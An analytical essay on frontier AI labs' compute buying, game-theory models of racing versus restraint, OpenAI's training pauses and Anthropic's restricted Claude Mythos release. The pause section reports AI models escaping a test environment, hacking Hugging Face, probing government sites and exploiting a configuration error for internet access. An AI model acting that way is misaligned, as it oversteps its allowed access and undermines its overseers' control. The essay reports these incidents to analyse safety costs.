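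Anthropic began to ration usage. In late March, some of its heaviest users reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. The company told subscribers that they would use up their allowances faster at peak hours. It also stopped some outside tools, including the AI agent OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. In April it admitted to Fortune (2026) that its infrastructure was "stretched", particularly at peak hours, and some customers said they had already canceled. Amodei preferred losing customers for a while to bankrupting the company by overestimating demand, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026).

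Labs that had ordered more compute than Anthropic were also short of it. OpenAI dropped its video model Sora, partly to free up compute, and set daily limits for Plus subscribers. Google had limited free access to Gemini 3 the previous November. GitHub and the coding tool Windsurf also introduced new limits in the spring, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Much of the rationing at Anthropic would therefore have happened even if Amodei had ordered more compute.

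In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, reported by Nick Patience, 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. The gap of 25 to 30 points is a rough measure of how much worse off Anthropic's customers were, but it probably overstates the effect of buying less compute. The survey also counted people who had used up their plan's allowance, which can happen even when a lab has plenty of chips, and Claude is especially popular with programmers, who tend to use a lot.

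Anthropic became profitable two years early, which by Amodei's model was another sign that it had ordered too little compute. It had told investors to expect profits from 2028. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, it then projected its first operating profit, $559 million, in the second quarter of 2026. It made $974 million.

### Renting from SpaceX

Anthropic went back to its main suppliers in April. It agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, and Broadcom agreed to supply about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips starting in 2027, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. (The industry measures data centers by the power they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Anthropic still needed more compute before 2027.

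Anthropic found compute at SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centers and has its own AI models. The first contract was for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. More deals followed, and by October Anthropic had arranged access to as much as $120.5 billion of SpaceX compute through 2029, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

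*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that the SpaceX agreements would cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. That is $37 billion a year, nearly the annual rate at which Anthropic was spending on all its compute in the third quarter. Anthropic can give notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March 2027. After that, it could leave both by paying for three more months, or about $9 billion, instead of the full $120.5 billion.

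SpaceX has the same right, so it could take the capacity away when Anthropic had no way to replace it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft pose a milder version of this problem, because they rent compute to Anthropic while competing with it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they could put their own needs first. In October, Anthropic was still struggling to get enough capacity from all three, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026).

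### The third-quarter bill

Anthropic's results for July to September show what this cost. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) takes its main figures from the amended prospectus of November 2, and Cape Fear Advisors calculated the ratios.

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
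| Compute per dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

About half of the compute, $5.0 billion, was short-term. Anthropic wrote that this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic didn't name the supplier, but SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of third-quarter revenue from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. TechCrunch instead linked the weaker margins to smaller cloud companies such as Britain's Nscale, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. SpaceX fits the numbers better because its reported revenue nearly matches the $5.0 billion of short-term compute.

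Anthropic's operating loss overstates what the hedge cost because it includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, which was unrelated to compute. Without that charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic has not published the difference in price between short-term and long-term compute, but it can be estimated from the accounts. If Anthropic had spent 48 cents on compute per dollar of revenue, as it did in the second quarter, third-quarter compute would have cost $8.2 billion, or $1.7 billion less than it did. If the whole difference came from the higher price, Anthropic paid about 50% extra for short-term compute. The fall in the adjusted margin, which Anthropic blamed mainly on short-term compute, suggests a smaller extra cost of about $0.7 billion. But Anthropic also became more efficient during the quarter, which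 will have hidden some of the extra cost. A reasonable guess is that the extra cost was $1–2 billion for the quarter, or 6–12% of revenue.

Lost sales are harder to estimate. If the shortage prevented a tenth of the sales Anthropic could otherwise have made, the company lost $1.9 billion of revenue, or about $1.0 billion after paying for compute at the second quarter's rate. The hedge would then cost roughly $2–3 billion a quarter. Nobody outside the company knows whether a tenth is the right figure. Futurum's survey counted interruptions, not lost sales, and a programmer who hits a limit may just come back later. These figures also exclude the research that Anthropic gave up to keep serving customers, which could be the largest loss if rivals used the time to get ahead.

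Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, less than the $6.8 billion it added in the second. A shortage of compute could explain the slowdown, but so could weaker demand. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), which draws on payments by more than 85,000 American businesses, reports that spending by the heaviest AI users peaked in July. If those customers had bought as much as they wanted, extra compute would have earned Anthropic little.

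### Whether it was worth the price

Anthropic could instead have booked the $5.0 billion of short-term compute in advance. At long-term prices, this would have cost about $3.3 billion a quarter, or $13 billion a year, on top of the $50 billion plan. That annual cost is more than Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025. If short-term compute costs 50% more than long-term compute, booking a unit ahead saves half its long-term price when customers need it and wastes the full price when they don't. Booking ahead therefore saves money on average only if the chance that customers will need the compute is above two-thirds. A lab expecting its growth to slow could reasonably have put the chance lower.

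This calculation slightly overstates the benefit of the hedge because it counts a unit that sits idle for a year as wasted. A company growing at anything like Anthropic's pace would probably use that unit the following year. But long contracts also commit the lab to pay in later years, when growth is even harder to predict.

The tenfold forecast turned out to be close to right for 2026, and a larger compute order for that year would have been profitable. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than twelve times what it had been a year earlier. If the company adds another $5.4 billion in the fourth quarter, its revenue will be running at about $90 billion a year, not far below the $100 billion that Amodei had been reluctant to count on.

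The forecast for 2027 looks much worse. Even if revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's rate of 47% a quarter, it will reach only about $460 billion a year by the end of 2027. An order for $1 trillion a year of compute would have ruined the company, as Amodei said. His caution about 2026 therefore cost Anthropic a few billion dollars, and the same caution about 2027 has probably saved it from bankruptcy. But avoiding such an order took little caution, because one lab could hardly have bought that much compute. By Amodei's own rough figures, all the compute that the industry builds in 2027 will cost about $300–600 billion a year.

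Anthropic does not seem to have lost its place in the market by being cautious. Its revenue grew faster than OpenAI's during the shortage. Customers who complained about limits mostly kept paying, perhaps because competing products had limits too. A lab that bought too little compute while its rivals had spare capacity would probably lose many more customers.

### How much of the hedge is left

By November Anthropic had signed far larger contracts. The October prospectus listed $542–567 billion of future compute and infrastructure, according to Forlini. A week later the amended version gave the full total, $895.4 billion, which the first version had left blank, as Rijo notes. Anthropic must pay at least $276.2 billion of that to Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

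About $70 billion in payments falls due in the year to September 2027. Cape Fear Advisors projected that Anthropic's revenue over the same period would be $193.6 billion if growth continues at the third quarter's rate, in which case the payments would take 36% of revenue. If growth slows sharply, it projected revenue of $81.7 billion, and the payments would take 86%, leaving little for staff or anything else.

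The later years depend even more on growth. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of the spending to come before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. To keep compute at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue to average more than $180 billion a year, up from an annual rate of $68 billion in the third quarter. It is still buying much less compute than Amodei's technical forecast would justify, but a long slowdown could now hurt it badly.

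Anthropic has some ways out besides the SpaceX notice. About $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions or comes with rights to terminate, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Much of this is less useful to Anthropic than it sounds, because many of the conditions concern whether suppliers can find financing, buildings or permits. Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda because Lambda missed a lease deadline, and up to $44.6 billion with Nscale depends on money that Nscale had not yet found, as Patience reported. Suppliers are most likely to fail when lenders have lost confidence in AI. Losing the contracts then might suit Anthropic if its own demand had fallen too, but if demand were still strong, it would lose capacity it badly needed. Nearly all the payments under these contracts come after September 2027, months after SpaceX gains the right to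 leave.

Through a program called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic works with partners to secure buildings and power early, and delays ordering chips until it knows better what it needs. Two of its earlier deals suggest how much this could save. Epoch AI found that five data centers for Anthropic, totaling 1.43 gigawatts, were financed with $15.2 billion of debt, or about $11 billion per gigawatt. The chips for slightly more than one gigawatt required $34.5 billion. If those figures are typical, a lab can secure the buildings and power, which take longest, for about a quarter of the total cost and decide on chips later. The risk is that chips will be scarce by then.

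Suppliers also carry part of the risk of overbuying. Broadcom agreed to cover up to $29 billion of lenders' losses on those chips if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the debt, which has this protection, and 8.5% on a smaller part that lacks it and is repaid last. Broadcom has since given a similar guarantee on a $63 billion deal. These guarantees make it easier for a young company to place big orders, but they don't reduce what Anthropic owes, so they protect lenders more than Anthropic if it buys too much.

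The neatest solution would be for customers to commit as well. Anthropic has been offering businesses lower rates if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments that they cannot cancel. According to Kahn, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come by June. That is a little over 1% of what its compute commitments later totaled.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI bought compute earlier than Anthropic and bought more of it. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. That puts its 2025 spending at about $17 billion. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year from $433 million in 2023, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). On that trend, it would have spent around $7 billion in 2025,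 less than half as much as OpenAI.

OpenAI bought more compute than Anthropic but earned less revenue. Together they were earning $105 billion a year by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Subtracting Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $68 billion leaves about $37 billion for OpenAI. On these rough figures, OpenAI was spending about $1.35 on compute for each dollar of revenue, and Anthropic 58 cents. However, OpenAI's customers ran into limits less often, and the company had more compute for research. That may yet matter more than a year's revenue, particularly if AI research speeds up as both labs expect.

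Anthropic's better ratio is largely due to the popularity of its coding tools, so careful ordering of compute can't explain all of it. A lab with the same spending plan and a less popular product would not have had the shortage or the profit. OpenAI has not cut back, and forecast that its data center capacity would grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 10 in 2027.

Microsoft instead ran short of buildings with power and cooling already in place. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, complained that he lacked these "warm shells" to plug chips into. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity* also cites Pichai's remark in February 2026 that capacity was the top question keeping Alphabet's leaders up at night. Even companies with enormous budgets could not end the shortage quickly, because it takes time to put up a building and connect it to the grid.

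Anthropic seems to have been partly lucky that SpaceX had a large block of working chips and was willing to rent them to a competitor just when Anthropic needed them. Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, said in February that he saw no relief from the shortage until 2028. If he is right, a lab that orders too little compute for 2027 may be unable to rent more at a price it can afford.

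## Slowing capability research while rivals continue

A lab with all the compute it wants can still hedge by using less of it to make its models more capable. Its leaders may expect fast progress and fear that the race will end in AI that nobody controls. Slowing down without assurance that rivals will do the same is called unilateral restraint.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to estimate the cost of slowing down while rivals continue. Gan, an economist, models three labs that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy them all. The inputs are illustrative, so the model is more useful for showing what the cost depends on than for predicting its size.

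### How far behind a slower lab falls

Each lab in the model divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and keeps the same shares throughout. At full speed, 50% goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The race starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months.

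A lab that halves its research does not take twice as long. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, so a cut also slows progress less than proportionally. And each lab's total compute doubles every six months whatever it does, so a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. If a lab puts a share x of its compute into research, it finishes after T months, where

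2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

At x = 0.5, T is 18. At x = 0.25, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or 3.59, and T is 22.1. Halving research's share of compute therefore delays the lab by about four months. The share would have to fall to 7.7% to delay it by a full year.

Finishing first helps a lab win the commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it, since customers can switch to a later model. Each month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so one month multiplies the odds by 1.08 and a year by about 2.5. If one lab finishes d months after two rivals that are level with each other, its chance of the prize is

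1 / (1 + 2e^(κd))

The table shows this chance for Gan's value of κ, and for values half and twice as large.

| Research share | Delay | Chance of the prize (κ = 0.075) | If κ is half as large | If κ is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 25% | 4.1 months | 27% | 30% | 21% |
| 7.7% | 12 months | 17% | 24% | 8% |

A lab that misses the prize still has a business. Gan values the prize at three times that business, so a lab level with its rivals expects two units of value, one from the business and one from its one-in-three chance of a prize worth three. Halving research lowers the total to about 1.81 units. Arriving later also reduces the total slightly, because Gan discounts future money at 3% a year. Altogether, the lab loses about 11% of its expected value, or about 27% if it falls a year behind.

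But slowing down also makes the lab more likely to survive. Gan's baseline puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if all three labs race. If one lab halves its research, Gan's figures for the risk at different research shares imply that this chance falls to about 72%. The chance of survival rises from 25% to nearly 28%, so the lab is about 11% more likely to receive whatever it hopes to earn. This gain almost cancels the loss, leaving the lab only about 1% worse off. Falling a year behind leaves it about 6% worse off.

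The near-balance is partly built in, because Gan chose κ so that 50% would be a lab's best research share when its rivals also choose 50%, and a lab rarely loses much by departing modestly from its best choice. Still, the result is a useful correction to the idea that any slowdown is commercially ruinous. A lab that believed Gan's inputs could slow down moderately without losing much, even if no rival followed.

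### Why each lab still prefers to race

Gan summarizes the incentive as a hurdle, the reduction in danger that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability corresponds to a hazard of 1.39, and a "1%" cut means the hazard falls by 0.01.

A one-month delay reduces a lab's expected value by 0.25% through discounting. It also lowers the lab's chance of winning the prize by about 1.7 percentage points. If the prize is worth three units and the lab's total stake is worth two, this lower chance reduces expected value by another 2.5%, for a total loss of 2.75%.

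The lab's own research produces only a third of the industry's hazard. If it delays alone, the hazard falls by a third as much as it would if all three labs delayed. The delay is therefore worthwhile to the lab only if a month's delay by everyone would cut the hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. For any number of labs, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In the baseline, N is 3, r is 0.25% and π is one half, because the prize is worth three units and the three businesses are worth one each.

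If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, no lab gains or loses a place in the race. One of them gets the prize whatever the pace, so a month's delay reduces the prize's value only by the 0.25% from discounting. Together, the labs would accept the delay if it cut the hazard by 0.25%, while a lab acting alone would require a cut of 8.3%, 33 times as much.

The hurdle that competing labs use leads them to put 50% of their compute into research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. The hurdle under the common rule leads them to put in 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% chance.

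Having more rivals makes restraint harder. With two labs, the hurdle is 5.0% and each lab puts 11% of its compute into research. With four labs, the hurdle is 10.6% and each puts in 95%, the maximum in the model.

### What one lab can achieve alone

Gan calculates that if one lab drops to the 0.06% share that a common rule would set, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. If the rivals stayed at 50%, the chance would be about 61%, so most of the reduction comes from the lab's own restraint.

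In exchange for this improvement, the lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls to around 1%. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even after accounting for its better odds of survival. Smaller cuts to research reduce the risk less, but the lab also gives up less. Dropping to 10% research, for example, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 68%.

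Rivals might respond to a small cut by speeding up. In Gan's model with three labs, they slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's ordinary business and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline is exactly at that threshold, so the model is little help in predicting how rivals would react to a modest slowdown. A voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each signatory would gain by breaking it. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September doesn't include such a pledge.

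### The assumptions that matter most

Gan assumed that labs devote half their compute to research and solved for the value of κ that would make this rational, rather than estimating κ from market data. If labs race partly because they copy each other, or because their leaders think the danger is small, then the commercial prize explains less of their behavior, and a lab loses less by delaying than the table suggests. If κ were half as large, labs in the model would devote only 8% of their compute to research.

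The 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18-month race both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan also reports results for a 25% chance, which lowers the hurdle from 8.3% to 1.7%. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed 50% share, because labs would race harder than that to earn their money sooner. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5–10%, although these estimate the overall risk, while Gan's figure assumes a rapid takeoff. A chief executive who believed the survey figures would find slowing down much less attractive than the baseline suggests.

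The value of delay also depends on what the lab learns from it. In the model, one year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. Gan fitted this rate to the AI Futures Project's judgment that a strict safety regime would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If the lab learned nothing about safety, slowing down would make things worse, because the world would spend longer with dangerous systems and be no better at controlling them.

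Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs. This probably overstates the cost of slowing research for a lab in Anthropic's position last summer, which had more demand than its compute could serve and could have sold some of the compute it took from research. But Gan also leaves out the customers a lab may lose before the race is over if its models fall behind. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether rivals have spare capacity to serve those customers.

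### When rivals can see and respond

In the best-known earlier model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each team chooses its level of safety once. Skimping on safety improves a team's chance of finishing first but makes disaster more likely if it wins. The danger grows as more teams join. Surprisingly, it also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, since a team that knows the race is close has more reason to skimp on safety.

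*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and both firms are in danger whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of what that knowledge can handle. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, they keep pace with safety knowledge out of self-interest, without any government making them. In between, either pattern can sustain itself, so the firms can get stuck racing when both would be better off keeping pace with safety knowledge.

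Suppose that each firm's profits grow by 10% a year if both advance at full speed, and that safety knowledge advances at 40% of that speed. Pacing capabilities to safety knowledge then gives up 60% of the growth, or 6 percentage points a year. Both firms are better off pacing if the danger from racing is equivalent to more than a 6% annual hazard. That alone won't make them pace, because each might gain by racing while the other holds back. Expecting the other firm to respond can deter each from doing so.

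But the response has to come quickly. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a cheating firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. More information about rivals therefore makes the race safer in their model, but more dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice*. Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem closer to the situation of today's labs, which constantly adjust their plans. But labs do keep strong models private. In September, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than its newly released GPT-6 Astra had proved a result on one of the Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

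Another difference from Gan's model matters a great deal to a lab thinking of slowing down alone. For Fudenberg and Koh, the danger depends only on the most capable firm. If one of two level firms stops and the other carries on, the danger is just as great as before. Gan counts a third of the danger from each lab, so one lab's restraint always helps somewhat. Gan's assumption fits accidents that any lab could cause during training. Fudenberg and Koh's is better for dangers that appear only at the frontier. (In a separate 2026 paper, the same two economists study a race in which stopping is irreversible, and focus on how quickly firms can monitor each other and whether they trust each other to act rationally.)

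*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the most pessimistic conclusion. In its model, the first player to deploy takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts both players equally. Waiting doesn't make a player any safer if its rival deploys, so the prospect of even an enormous catastrophe deters neither of them. This holds only if the rival will deploy whatever the player does and the player's own system wouldn't add to the danger.

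### An experiment on falling behind

These models assume that decision-makers calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simplified race for money. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs, and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company that chose between safe and unsafe development in every round.

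Safe development moved a player one step forward, and unsafe development moved a player one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. It earned 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while safe development earned 1 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

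Only the winner, or both players if they tied, bore the risk of unsafe development. A player who had chosen it in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their points, depending on the group, and a player who had chosen it in half the rounds had half that chance.

The table shows roughly what a player could expect from making the same choice in every round of a nine-round race, the average length.

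| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109 | 61 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 49 | 27 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12 | 7 |

At 10%, unsafe development pays better whatever the rival does. At 60%, a player choosing only between safe and unsafe development does best by matching the rival. At 90%, unsafe development pays far less than safe development against a safe rival, and only slightly more against an unsafe one.

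Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they found no difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, also did not predict their choices in the race.

In analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later.

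The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Being ahead did not have the same effect on players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves.

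As the table shows, copying the rival was often the sensible choice in this game, so players who did it were not necessarily panicking. A reckless player could ruin only themselves, whereas the main worry about frontier AI is that one lab's recklessness could ruin others. Online participants playing a few rounds are also very different from executives with boards and billions of dollars of compute on order. Still, the experiment gives some support to the models' assumption that a lab's restraint depends at least as much on what its rivals do as on how dangerous its leaders think the work is.

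In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play responded quite differently to their rivals, and some changed their choices when the researchers merely relabeled the options. The models are therefore poor stand-ins for human decision-makers.

### OpenAI's partial pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. On August 18, OpenAI said it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems (Reuters, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists what the company had stopped.

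| Work that stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet | From just after the incident; OpenAI restarted runs one by one under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 |
| Many training and evaluation jobs for the upcoming model Astra | Still paused on August 18 |

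Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first, so the pause favored the kind of research that makes delay valuable in Gan's model.

OpenAI wrote that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Its president had put 2026 compute spending at $50 billion. If half of this was for research, and all of the research compute had sat idle for two weeks, OpenAI would have wasted about $1 billion of compute, which is a rough upper limit. The real figure was probably much lower, because many jobs kept running and the company could use some of the idle chips for other things.

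The lost time could have mattered more than the wasted chips. If the labs are already in the kind of race Gan describes, finishing two weeks late would lower OpenAI's chance of winning by less than one percentage point. A permanent slowdown from the new safeguards could reduce that chance more. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. If that overhead applied to all research compute, the 18-month race would take about a month longer.

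The pause did little visible commercial damage. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about two weeks after disclosing the pause. It might have released the model sooner without the pause, and the largest run it held back was presumably for a later release, so some of the damage may not show up for months.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had slowed down too. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. Both companies had recently endorsed an open letter calling for a coordinated way to slow frontier AI development. OpenAI's slowdown therefore doesn't show what it would have lost if Anthropic had continued at full speed.

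The pauses are slight evidence against Tan's prediction that smaller disasters will not slow the race. But each lab had selfish reasons to stop. A model that breaks into other companies' systems is a legal and commercial problem for the lab that trained it, and both labs were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. If so, the labs may have lost time without getting most of the safety benefit.

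OpenAI soon had to pause training again, for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The pause followed a September incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training had resumed by October 24, so the pause lasted less than eight weeks. If it delayed OpenAI by that long while rivals kept going, Gan's formula implies that OpenAI's chance of winning the prize fell by about three percentage points.

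## Holding back finished models and paying for safety work

A lab that has already trained a powerful model can still keep it from the public or sell it with restrictions. In the meantime, it loses money customers would have paid. Rivals may also win those customers' loyalty and the usage data that would have improved the lab's next model. Safety work also takes compute and staff away from research and products.

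Withholding a finished model usually costs a lab less than pausing research, because the lab can still use the model internally. The cost also depends on whether the lab has spare compute. A lab with idle chips loses all the revenue the new model would have brought in. A lab that is already rationing customers' access would have had to run the new model on chips taken from older models, so it loses only the extra revenue those chips would have earned.

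OpenAI initially withheld its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear that people would use it to write convincing fake text, as Nolan (2026) recalls in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*. Amodei was working there at the time. OpenAI did not yet have a business selling language models, so GPT-2 is a poor guide to the commercial cost of withholding a model. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $30 billion when it made a similar decision in April 2026.

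### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Within a few weeks, Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

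Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. That was roughly five times the price of Opus, Anthropic's best public model.

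Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company assesses and limits the dangers of more capable models. The policy did not require the restriction on Mythos, according to a footnote in the model's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic thought the risk of catastrophe was low, and that the risk from new biological or chemical weapons would stay low even with a general release. It was mainly worried about cyberattacks.

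| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Early version of Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff |
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | About 50 partners |
| Mid-April | Opus 4.7, less capable than Mythos | Everyone |
| June 2 | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organizations, once they met security requirements |
| June 9 | Fable 5, a restricted version of the new Mythos 5 | Everyone |

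Independent commentators disagreed about the danger. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction sounded necessary to him. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to a widely repeated comparison in which Mythos turned Firefox bugs into working attacks 72% of the time and an earlier model only 1%, because Anthropic had run the test on an imitation of Firefox that lacked critical defenses. The objection to the 72% figure is fair, but it doesn't apply to the flaws in real software that developers have since confirmed and patched.

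Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got around the restriction on the day of the announcement and kept using Mythos regularly. Access by a few curious users is much less dangerous than open sale, which would make the model available to criminal groups. But a lab that gives up revenue to withhold a model gets less protection in return if it can't secure its partners' access.

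### Other reasons to withhold it

Anthropic may have had other motives. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Nolan that the partnership was good for Anthropic's brand as well as for safety, since it "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world." Those officers influence what large companies buy. But Anthropic would also have gotten plenty of publicity from selling a model that beat all its competitors.

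The shortage of compute is a more convincing explanation. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security startup Charlemagne Labs, shared Anthropic's concern about misuse but told Nolan that the company probably didn't have the chips to serve such a large model to everyone. Anthropic was already rationing its existing models that spring. However, it put a model of the same class on general sale in June, when it was still short of compute.

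Withholding a model also makes it harder to copy through distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argues in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that open-source developers, mostly Chinese, have used distillation to turn the leading labs' models into commodities. Anthropic is clearly concerned about distillation, because it built defenses against it into Fable 5, but there is no direct evidence that this concern was a reason for holding back Mythos.

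The security concern was probably real, and because compute was short, the lab gave up much less by acting on it. A lab with plenty of idle chips would have found the same decision harder.

### What the delay cost

Amodei told Bloomberg's Emily Chang in a June interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially. He gave no figure, and he had some incentive to make the sacrifice sound large. The company's accounts allow a rough estimate of the cost.

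Nine weeks passed between the announcement and the general release. At its average rate for the second quarter, Anthropic earned about $8 billion in that time. It had few spare chips, so an earlier release of Mythos would mostly have taken chips from Opus. If Mythos needed five times as much compute per token and sold for five times the price, each chip would have earned the same with either model, and the delay would have cost almost nothing. If instead a quarter of the chips had moved to Mythos and earned 40% more, the delay would have cost about $800 million. Both the share of chips and the 40% are invented, but a loss of many billions is hard to reach without assuming more chips than Anthropic had.

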